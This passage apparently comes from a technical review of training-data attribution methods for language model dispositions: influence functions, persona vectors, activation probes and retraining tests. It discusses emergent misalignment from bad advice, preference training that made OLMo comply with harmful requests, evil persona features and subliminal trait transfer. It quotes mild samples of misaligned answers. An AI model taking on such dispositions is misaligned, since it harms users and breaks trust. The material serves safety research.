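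In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether the effect of removing one training example can be distinguished from this noise. They trained image classifiers 10 times with the example and 10 times without it, saved five versions from each run, and applied a t-test to the difference in loss. On a small set of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the starting parameters varied but 0.025 when only the batch composition varied. On small photographs, the two values were 0.69 and 0.49. Consistent effects were rare among pairs of training and test images, and the researchers recommend trusting attribution only for pairs that show one.

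Starting parameters should matter less in fine-tuning, where every run begins from the same pretrained model and only the small LoRA matrices differ. This may be why Paulo and colleagues found fairly high correlations, while Lee and colleagues found almost none between language models trained from scratch.

Even the order of two training examples can change an influence score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, swapped the first two images of the digit 1 in a training run and left the rest of the order unchanged. The first image had a high influence score when it came earlier and a much lower one when it came later. They also point out that averaging over runs can hide differences that matter when choosing which example to remove. Removing one example might always raise accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The averages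 are equal, but someone who plans to retrain only once would prefer to remove the first example.

The f-INE method estimates a training example's influence by comparing two distributions of gradient similarities. At many points during training, it measures how similar the gradient of a test question is to the gradient of a batch that contains the example, and to the gradient of a batch that doesn't. The easier it is to tell the two distributions apart, the higher the example's influence.

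f-INE was tested on a negative attitude toward Joe Biden or abortion, instilled in Llama-3.1-8B by adding 50 biased examples on each topic to a fine-tuning set. Ten multiple-choice questions per topic served as queries. For Biden, the top 20 percent of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 percent of the biased examples, compared with 44 percent for LESS.

Across three training runs, f-INE's scores also varied 64 percent less than those from *LESS*, measured by the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. That ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. The last step of f-INE picks the most extreme of many candidate values, which tends to keep scores away from zero, so part of the improvement may come from larger means rather than more consistent scores. Panda and colleagues don't report how much the language models' top-ranked lists overlapped between runs.

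Grouping the training data can also make the results more stable. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks and recorded how they generated each one. Influence scores for single tasks had a rank correlation of 0.85 across seeds and saved versions of the model, and combining the scores by the mechanism that generated the tasks raised it to 0.91. Redundant tasks can swap ranks without changing which kind of task matters, and the same is probably true of documents that teach a model to refuse.

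### Separate prompts for scoring and testing

Removing the top-scoring documents and retraining the model is a partly circular test if the researcher uses the same prompts to score the documents and to measure the behavior afterward. The scores partly reflect whatever is peculiar to those prompts, so the removal should work better on them than on new ones.

Paulo and colleagues addressed this by scoring with half of their questions and testing on all 44, including the half used for scoring. If the scores had worked only on the questions that produced them, the differences in misalignment between the tenths would have been roughly half as large as when scoring with the full set. They were about the same, so the scores must also have worked on the other half.

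Some questions in one half may have been similar to questions in the other, though. Two of the 44 are about scuba diving without training, two are about making money quickly, and two come from someone who fears she is pregnant after her partner has disappeared. A random split can separate the questions in each pair. Splitting by topic is safer because it keeps all the versions of a question in the same half.

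In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, removing mismatched pairs from the training data reduced refusals of harmless requests. However, the prompts used to select those pairs and the prompts used to test the retrained model came from overlapping pools, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. This makes the design weaker than that of Luo and colleagues' abstention study, which kept the two sets of prompts separate.

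The judge model can introduce a similar circularity. Paulo and colleagues used Qwen 3 32B both to weight the query gradients and to measure the outcome. If Qwen tended to score short answers low, the attribution scores would favor training examples that promote short answers, and removing those examples would appear to reduce misalignment. Qwen's close agreement with GPT-4.1-mini limits how large this effect could be, but scoring with one judge and testing with another would be a better check.

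With enough prompts, a researcher can use separate sets to rank the documents, to rescore the top ones without the luck that helped them get there, and to measure the behavior after retraining. If all three sets come from the same source, this checks for sampling error but not for gaps in the source, such as a lack of medical-advice requests in a refusal set. One way to look for such gaps is to test on a category of prompts not used in the scoring, as Paulo and colleagues did.

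## Averaging activations instead of gradients

A query gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion entries. The model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, have only a few thousand entries per token at each layer. Many dispositions correspond roughly to a direction in these activations. For example, when a model gives sycophantic answers, its activations tend to lie further along a particular direction. Researchers can find this direction by averaging activations over examples, then rank training documents by how far the model's activations lie along it when it reads each document.

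The simplest method is to average the activations over answers that show the behavior and subtract the average over answers that don't. Suppose the activations have three entries, with an average of $(3,5,1)$ for misaligned answers and $(1,5,1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $v = (2,0,0)$. Features that both kinds of answer share, such as being in English, cancel out, as they do when a researcher subtracts the gradients of a comparison set. A document's score can then be the dot product of $v$ and the document's average activations, so a document with average activations $(4,0,2)$ scores 8 and one with $(0,9,9)$ scores 0.

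### Probes, persona vectors and activation shifts

A linear probe is a classifier that takes activations $a$ as input. Training finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^\top a + b$ is positive for texts with some property and negative for the rest. The weights $w$ then serve as the direction. Researchers also use "probe" for a plain difference of averages.

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate that difference. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a version with four steps:

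1. Write instructions that bring out a trait, such as evil, and opposite instructions that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer a set of prompts under both. One prompt is about finding a neighbor's lost wallet, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
3. Have a judge model score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail either check.
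4. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract the second group's average from the first's.

The usual way to check $v$ is steering, or adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the trait becomes stronger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from saved versions of OLMo 3 7B and found ones that worked after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. Very early vectors could steer the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. So quite different directions can pass this test, and they could rank training documents very differently.

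An activation shift is the difference in average activations between two models, rather than between two instructions. Researchers run a model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, average the activations of each version, and subtract. The difference includes everything the fine-tuning changed, so it is better to compare against a second model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field than against the original.

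### From Concept Influence to a dot product

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues combine a direction with the influence function. They keep the formula and change the measurement function. Instead of the loss on an answer, $f$ is how far the activations at one layer point along $v$ when the model processes a query $x$:

$$f(\theta) = v^\top a_\theta(x), \qquad I_v(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

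Ordinary influence functions had traced the answer about revenge to legal terms and dining. With an "evil" vector as $v$, the top groups for that answer were about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

This score takes as much compute as an ordinary influence score. Kowal and colleagues then simplify it to a dot product. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the query's activations with respect to the parameters, $J_z$ the same matrix for the training document, and $g_z$ the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations. By the chain rule, $\nabla f = J_x^\top v$ and $\nabla L(z) = J_z^\top g_z$. The second equation covers only parameters up to the chosen layer, because later ones can't affect $f$. In the last two rows of the table, $p$ is the document's prompt, $y$ its answer, and $y'$ the model's own answer to $p$.

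| Score | Formula | What the step drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Influence | $-v^\top J_x H^{-1} J_z^\top g_z$ | |
| Without curvature | $-v^\top J_x J_z^\top g_z$ | The effect of the other training data |
| Without derivatives of the activations | $-v^\top g_z$ | The query |
| Projection difference | $v^\top\big(a(p,y) - a(p,y')\big)$ | The gradient |
| Vector filter | $v^\top a(p,y)$ | What the model already does |

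If the layer is a single matrix $W$ with $a = Wh$, then $J_x J_z^\top = (h_x^\top h_z)\,I$, where $h_x^\top h_z$ measures how much a weight change learned on the document carries over to the query. Removing the query in the third row replaces $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity, which assumes that every document carries over equally well.

The next step is the roughest approximation. The vector $-g_z$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Projection difference, which comes from the original work on persona vectors, instead uses the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer. The two vectors are often related, but they don't necessarily point the same way.

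The last step matters when the model already shows some of the behavior. Suppose two training answers have projections of 5 and 2 onto $v$, while the model's own answers to the same prompts have projections of 5 and −1. The vector filter ranks the first answer higher. Projection difference scores the answers 0 and 3, so it ranks the second higher, because the first would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

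On 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds. Projection difference took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's own answers. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not including the time to estimate the curvature. The two faster scores also need only the original model, so a developer can compute them before fine-tuning.

### Tests on four misalignment datasets

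Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school math problems from GSM8K. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a judge model rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets for evil in Qwen. The scores that take less compute beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the math problems, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. One of the wrong solutions doubles the number for "half as many clips" instead of halving it. An arithmetic mistake like this doesn't resemble evil, so there is little reason to expect its activations to point along an evil direction,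 even if training on many such mistakes makes the model worse.

The ranking of the methods depended on the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference beat influence functions on every dataset and was the best method on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, influence functions did worse on both traits than the methods that use a vector.

The gradient baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Its query averaged the gradients of at most five answers, the ones that showed the trait most strongly, with no comparison answers subtracted. The persona vector, however, comes from a contrast between many answers. Some of Concept Influence's advantage could therefore come from a better average, and a centered gradient query over many prompts might close part of the gap.

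The methods also disagreed about individual examples. Scores from the three methods that use a vector generally agreed more with each other than the two scores that take less compute did with influence functions. Even Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which use the same training-data gradients, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, except on medical advice. Rankings this different can still all pass a removal test because half of the data is harmful.

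A less artificial test used OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of the reduction in the evil score could come from training on less data, since the score rose with the amount of data. But the vector filter had the best overall results of the methods compared, probably because toxic conversations are easy to recognize from their text.

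### Preference training in OLMo 2

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a side effect of DPO in OLMo 2 7B. The model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after DPO. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the model refused before DPO but complied in 95 percent of its answers afterward.

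To find a direction for this behavior, they had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 on which OLMo complied only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. They then ran both versions' answers through the model from before DPO, averaged the differences, and compared the result with the difference within each training pair:

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big(a(x_j, y_j^{\text{after}}) - a(x_j, y_j^{\text{before}})\big), \qquad d_i = a(x_i, y_i^{\text{accepted}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}}).$$

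A pair's score is the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_i$. This resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. As a check, steering the earlier model with $b$ made it comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present.

In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-ranked pairs were the reverse. Xiao and Aranguri changed the training data in three ways, repeated DPO, and tested the models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real user conversations.

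| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

The larger effect of switching the labels is unsurprising, because switching trains the model to refuse as well as undoing the harm. Switching slightly lowered math scores, and both removing and switching pairs made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. The last row, which excludes four of the twenty language models that wrote the answers, is also a much larger intervention. If the models contributed equally, excluding four would remove about 37 percent of the pairs, compared with 8 percent in the first row.

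With 30,000 pairs removed, ranking by activations did better than both a judge model that compared the toxicity of the two answers in each pair and a version of *LESS* adapted to DPO. Both alternatives did better than ranking by activations at the smallest removal. The *LESS* version trained on 5 percent of the data and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers, so the comparison doesn't show how EK-FAC would have done.

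Scoring all the pairs cost about \$30 with activations, \$320 with gradients and \$500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 requests. To find them, two versions of the model each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it. That made 3.2 million answers to generate and judge, about four times as many as the judge scored in the training data. Using activations therefore saves money only for someone who reuses the direction or can find suitable prompts more cheaply.

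Averaging may also have hidden some relevant pairs. When choosing which source models to exclude, Xiao and Aranguri got the best results by comparing each pair with each of the 150 difference vectors and taking the maximum.

They also looked for behaviors without specifying them in advance. They computed difference vectors for random user prompts and random training pairs, took the cosine of every combination, and clustered the resulting matrix. Two clusters of prompts contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer during DPO. The training pairs for one cluster rewarded compliance, but those for the other rewarded refusal, so in the second case the model had learned the opposite of what the pairs taught. Other clusters reflected formatting and longer greetings. The clustering showed that the model had become more compliant with harmful requests in general, but they had already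 noticed the role of formatting instructions in user conversations and don't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses similar differences to predict what DPO will change. It describes activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few recognizable features from a large learned dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B and about 260,000 preference pairs, the differences between accepted and rejected answers explained 90 percent of the variation in how groups of features changed after training, and 58 percent when the predictions were about particular kinds of prompts.

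Some of those narrower changes disappear in an overall average. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same work, general tests showed almost no change in sycophancy, even though the model had started to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics.

### Pretraining documents that activate persona features

Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen a villainous persona that the model already learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text such a persona could come from. They fine-tuned two versions of each of four open models, one on subtly harmful advice and one, for comparison, on good advice in the same fields. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they averaged the activation over 44 prompts in each version, then subtracted the good-advice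 average from the harmful-advice average.

From the features that shifted most, they hand-picked 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steered the well-behaved models with each one. Only 25 of these made a model misaligned. The strongest, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", led Gemma 3 27B to give misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well steering with it worked, so a large averaged shift is weak evidence that a feature drives the behavior.

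Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents by their average activation on each of 23 features. Fan-site pages about villains and accounts of coercion and domination came up repeatedly, while the sarcasm features responded to mocking posts on many subjects.

After training on these documents, which the researchers had turned into prompts and answers with the wording largely intact, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 percent of the time. In the run with that rate, 32 percent of its answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Pairs it based on random documents gave a misalignment rate of 4.0 percent. So the content of the documents mattered, but only when it was put in the form of an assistant's answers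 or in a language model's phrasing, and the experiment didn't separate these two possibilities. The researchers also used the feature only to narrow the million documents to 50,000. Language models then picked the final 1,000, partly by how misaligned the documents seemed.

None of this shows that such documents created the persona. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so the web documents only stand in for it. Also, if a usable evil direction exists after 0.22 percent of pretraining, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found, nearly all the documents that activate it come later. They may strengthen or refine the direction, but they can't have been needed to form it.

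### Whether similarity is evidence of causation

A causal explanation must show that the direction affects the behavior and that training on the document moves the model along the direction. Steering tests whether the direction affects the behavior, but testing the document's effect requires training with and without it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accordingly presents its ranking of training data as a measure of similarity and makes no claim about influence.

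There is a special case in which similarity equals influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, consider a model with fixed features $\phi(x)$ and a trainable output $w^\top \phi(x)$. Suppose that one training step of size $\eta$ simply pushes the output up on document $z$. The weights become $w + \eta\,\phi(z)$, and the output on a query $q$ rises by

$$\eta\,\phi(q)^\top \phi(z),$$

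which is the similarity score times a constant. Real training doesn't push the same way on every document. The push depends on the answer that the document teaches and on how likely the model already finds it, and a plain similarity score ignores both. Comparing accepted with rejected answers restores some of this information, which may be why activations worked well on preference data.

Resemblance is also not enough to pick the most influential examples. In the bad-advice study by Paulo and colleagues, a harmfulness classifier separated bad advice from good almost perfectly but was no better than EK-FAC at choosing which examples to remove.

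A document can also cause a behavior without resembling it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) made a model prefer one animal, either by steering or with an instruction, and had it write 30,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those lists came to prefer the same animal. The original model's activations on the lists showed no trace of the animal's direction, so a vector filter would not have detected them.

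When steering had produced the preference, the gradient $g_z$, averaged over the lists, aligned with the direction in Gemma 2B and more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. The term $-v^\top g_z$ still carried the useful signal, which disappeared when activations replaced the gradient. When an instruction had produced the preference, neither gradients nor activations gave a usable signal, even though Llama then picked the target animal almost every time.

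Activation scores thus take little compute and can give a reason to suspect a document, but a low score doesn't rule the document out. The 63 percent reduction in OLMo 2 is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped cause that behavior, because it comes from retraining. The method may not work as well for other dispositions. On OLMo 3, Rosser and Lee found that probes, judge models and EK-FAC all failed to beat random removal for most of the behaviors they tested.

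## Testing the scores by retraining

Attribution methods often rank different documents as most important, and a high score from any of them is only a prediction. In a retraining test, researchers check the prediction directly by changing the training data according to the scores, training a new model, and measuring whether its behavior rate changes as predicted.

### The removal test

The usual version has six steps:

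1. Score every training document for the disposition, using one set of prompts.
2. Remove the highest-scoring share of the documents, say 20 percent.
3. Train a new model on the rest, from the same starting model and with the same settings.
4. Measure the behavior rate on prompts that played no part in the scoring.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after removing a random 20 percent instead.
6. Repeat everything from step 2 with several random seeds, drawing a new random 20 percent each time, and compare the average rates.

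Researchers often also remove the lowest-scoring share of documents, as *Concept Influence* does, which should raise the rate. If removing the highest-scoring share and removing the lowest-scoring share each lower the rate, the method may have found documents with large effects without correctly identifying whether they raise or lower it.

The random baseline is necessary because removing data also shortens training. Paulo and colleagues' 5,900 examples of bad advice make 369 training steps in batches of 16, and removing 20 percent leaves 295. *LoRIF* (2026) compares two attribution methods by removing blocks of Wikipedia text from the training data of a small GPT-2 model, and notes that any comparison with the full-data model includes this effect. If two models are each missing the same number of blocks, they train for the same number of steps, so the difference between them depends only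 on which blocks are missing. Another solution is to repeat some of the remaining documents to restore the original number of steps.

A removal test also goes beyond what an influence score is defined to estimate. Matlin and colleagues stress that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing it are three different interventions, and that an estimate for one may not hold for another. They also recommend measuring other abilities after every change to the data, since a model that has learned less overall may also misbehave less.

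### Training on one part of the ranking

The reverse test trains only on the top-ranked share of documents. It shows whether those documents can produce the behavior alone, while removal shows whether the rest of the data can produce it. The two tests can give very different results. If 1,000 documents all teach a model to refuse in the same way, removing any 200 of them may change little, yet training on any 200 may produce nearly the full refusal rate.

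Both tests use only the ends of the ranking, so a method could pass them by finding a few strong documents at each end and ordering the rest arbitrarily. To check the middle, researchers train a separate model on each tenth of the ranking. If the behavior rate rises steadily from the lowest tenth to the highest, the scores are informative throughout the ranking.

These tests also need a random subset of equal size as a baseline, because a model trained on 5 percent of the data can behave quite differently from one trained on all of it, whichever 5 percent is used.

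### How large a difference could be noise

In the bad-advice study, each model's misalignment rate comes from 440 answers. If the answers were independent, a rate of 45 percent would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{440}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. But the 440 answers are 10 answers to each of 44 questions, and answers to the same question tend to agree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling them as if they were independent. On one reading test with several questions per passage, taking the grouping into account tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

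Miller works through a case in which the questions' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance of a single answer around its question's rate averages 1/6. With 44 questions and 10 answers to each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{44}\left(\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{6}\right)} \approx 0.048,$$

twice the naive figure. It may be tempting to reduce this noise by lowering the sampling temperature, so that the model gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against it, because the model then behaves differently, and the differences between questions can grow. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, they triple.

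The 4.8 points describe how far the rate might be from the rate over all the questions one could have asked. A retraining test compares two models on the same questions, so much of this uncertainty cancels. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. If removing data changed the rate by the same amount on every question, only the random variation from sampling the answers would remain. In the example above, that variation is 1.9 points for one model and 2.8 for the difference between two.

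Training also adds noise. Suppose that runs on the same data differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, on top of the 1.9 points from sampling. With one run per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 6.3 points, which would hide a real effect of 5 points. With 12 independent runs per condition, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, combining 4 random initializations with 3 orders of the data, so the runs are not fully independent. If the 4 points came entirely from the initialization, and the two conditions used different initializations, the standard error would be 2.9 points rather than 1.8.

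An average can hide differences between runs, so it is worth reporting the spread as well as the mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a small regression task in which removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

### Removing bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ran all of these tests. The table shows the removal results for OLMo after training on wrong career advice.

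| Training data | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Without the 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| Without the 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Without the 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| Without the 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

WildGuard, an open classifier for harmful requests and answers, labels every example in this dataset unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to that label. They note that nobody calibrated these probabilities for ranking pieces of bad advice, and that a better measure of harmfulness may exist.

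The 5-point drop is modest and, with one run per condition, could easily have been chance. The 15-point gap between removing the two ends is much harder to attribute to chance. The car and education datasets also showed a gap in the same direction. EK-FAC produced slightly larger gaps than gradient cosine, which needs no curvature estimate and runs much faster. Repeating examples to restore the original number of training steps made almost no difference, so shorter training doesn't explain the results.

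Removing bad advice can make a model worse. The low-ranked examples are still bad advice, but much of it is mild. One of the ten lowest-ranked answers recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. One of the ten highest-ranked answers tells a customer-service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Another tells a would-be programmer to learn only outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting.

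The earlier one-parameter model, which learns the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, behaves the same way. Deleting the 1 raises the average from 3 to 3.67, but training only on the 1 would also move a model up if it started at 0. Similarly, training on mildly bad advice can make a well-behaved model worse, but a model that also trains on much worse advice can end up better with the mild advice than without it.

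To find out what the influential examples have in common, Paulo and colleagues had a judge model grade each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrong and overconfident advice, but choosing training examples by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The influence scores therefore show which examples affect the misalignment rate, but not why they affect it.

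### Training on small shares

When the researchers trained on only 5 percent of the career advice (295 examples), the misalignment rate was as high as 60 percent with the most influential examples and about 20 percent with the least influential. A random 5 percent gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset, and adding more data lowered the rate. The random 5 percent is therefore the right baseline, since comparing the 60 percent with the full dataset's 45 percent would overstate the effect of the ranking.

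Training on 1 percent of the data produced little misalignment. This is weak evidence about the examples, because 59 of them fill only four batches and the learning rate normally takes 10 steps to reach its full value. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of steps in the full run, the top 1 percent produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, and the bottom 1 percent produced hardly any. So a few dozen examples, seen about a hundred times each, can make the model broadly misaligned.

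The results for tenths of the data were similar. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Across the whole ranking, the rate tended to rise with influence, though not at every step. WildGuard's ranking also showed a trend, but in most cases a weaker one.

Some of these differences reflect how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the full dataset, the model gave bad career advice about 95 percent of the time. After training on only the least influential 20 percent, it did so slightly less than 80 percent of the time. A low-ranked example may produce less broad misalignment partly because it teaches the model less about giving bad career advice. Comparing subsets that produce bad career advice at the same rate could separate the two effects, by showing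 whether broad misalignment still differs.

### Why the better classifier filtered slightly worse

WildGuard is meant to tell harmful text from harmless text, so it might seem at a disadvantage when every example is harmful. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a dataset of half good and half bad advice. On this dataset, WildGuard's AUC, the chance of ranking a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice, was 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20 percent of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top 20 percent.

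The AUC covers the whole dataset, but the test removes only the top fifth. In a set of 1,000 examples, 500 are bad advice and the test removes 200. All 200 of WildGuard's choices are bad advice, as are about 192 (96 percent) of EK-FAC's. Either way, about 300 pieces of bad advice stay in the training data, so the outcome depends mostly on which ones remain. EK-FAC left about 8 more than WildGuard and still produced a slightly better model, which suggests that the ones it removed did more damage on average.

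An AUC doesn't reflect this, because it treats all bad examples as equal. A classifier that ranked all the bad advice above all the good advice would score a perfect 1, even if it ordered the bad advice at random. If the researchers removed half of the data, WildGuard would probably do better than EK-FAC, since it would remove nearly all the bad advice and EK-FAC would leave more of it behind. A classifier is the simpler choice when the harmful part of a dataset is easy to recognize and a developer can discard all of it. Attribution is more useful when all the examples look equally harmful or when the developer can remove only a small share of them.

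### Scores from other models

Paulo and colleagues also tested gradient cosine on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was less misaligned when retrained without the 20 percent of data ranked most influential for that model than when retrained without the 20 percent ranked least influential. The gap was sometimes smaller than OLMo's but usually larger than the gap from WildGuard's ranking.

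The ranking of examples by importance was only partly consistent across models. On the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. On career and education advice, some pairs had negative correlations.

Correlations can't show which scores are right, so the researchers retrained OLMo on data filtered with other models' scores. Filtering with most of these scores still moved the misalignment rate in the expected direction, but the gap between removing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring data was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Retraining Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

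Scores did not reliably transfer better between models of the same family. The best scores for a Qwen or Llama model sometimes came from another family. Within Qwen 2.5, the 14-billion-parameter model's scores worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model, but they recovered only half of the gap that the smaller model's own scores produced.

A researcher who can't compute gradients for a large model may want to score the data with a small one. These results suggest that the small model's scores will identify some of the right examples but miss many of the most influential ones. The approach can work better in other settings. According to Matlin and colleagues, the tokens that IF-Guide selected with a 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models of up to a billion parameters. Those models shared a pretraining corpus, and different models' scores may match more closely for toxic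 text than for degrees of bad career advice.

### Why adding up scores can mispredict a group

A removal test deletes many documents at once, so predicting its result means adding up their separate scores. This assumes that the documents' effects are additive, as Quirke and colleagues state in the Bergson paper. The sum can be far off when documents, such as two copies of the same text, can substitute for each other.

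In a simple example, a model has two parameters, and $f = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ measures refusal. Ten similar transcripts each add a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, which pulls $\theta_1$ toward 1. One unusual transcript adds a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta_2 - 1)^2$. A penalty of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on each parameter pulls it back toward zero. If $k$ transcripts affect a parameter, the total loss is lowest at $\theta = k/(k+1)$, so training gives $\theta_1 \approx 0.91$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$.

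| Removed | Drop in refusal predicted by influence | Actual drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the ten similar transcripts | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| All ten | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| The unusual transcript | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Removing one of the ten hardly matters because the other nine teach the same thing. The ten scores add up to only a third of the unusual transcript's score, but the group as a whole matters almost twice as much as that transcript.

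Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive the size of this error for identical copies of one training example in a linear classifier. Let $c$ be the curvature that each copy adds to the training loss and $h$ the total curvature. When only one parameter is involved, their result is

$$\text{actual effect} \approx \frac{\text{predicted effect}}{1 - kc/h}.$$

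In the example, $c = 1$ and $h = 11$ for the ten similar transcripts. Removing all ten gives a denominator of $1/11$, so the true effect is 11 times the prediction. The error is largest when the group supplies most of the curvature, because little else constrains the parameter once the group is gone.

Koh and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such errors mostly didn't spoil the predictions on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the examples. Many of the groups consisted of similar examples, to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. The predictions were usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. On a larger language dataset, where each group was the work of one crowdworker,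 the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86.

They could not explain why the rankings were so good. They constructed artificial datasets on which the predicted effect had the wrong sign. They left open whether the results extend to neural networks.

Later results for neural networks are less encouraging. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of groups of similar training examples in six combinations of dataset and model, including several small neural networks. The rank correlation between a group's summed influence and the true effect of removing it ranged from strong to almost zero.

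Their correction takes into account that $f$ itself curves. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, so that removing document $i$ moves the parameters by about $u_i/N$, and let $u_S$ be the sum of $u_i$ over the group $S$. The estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S,$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The left-hand term is the usual sum of influences. The other term adds up a contribution $u_i^\top H_f u_j$ for every pair of documents, which is large when both documents change $f$ in similar ways. Including it improved the rank correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

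Behavior rates have this kind of curvature because they level off near 0 and 100 percent. If two documents each raise the log-odds of refusal by 2 and the starting rate is 50 percent, either document alone raises the rate to 88 percent, a gain of 38 points. Together they raise it to 98 percent, whereas adding their separate gains would give an impossible 126 percent.

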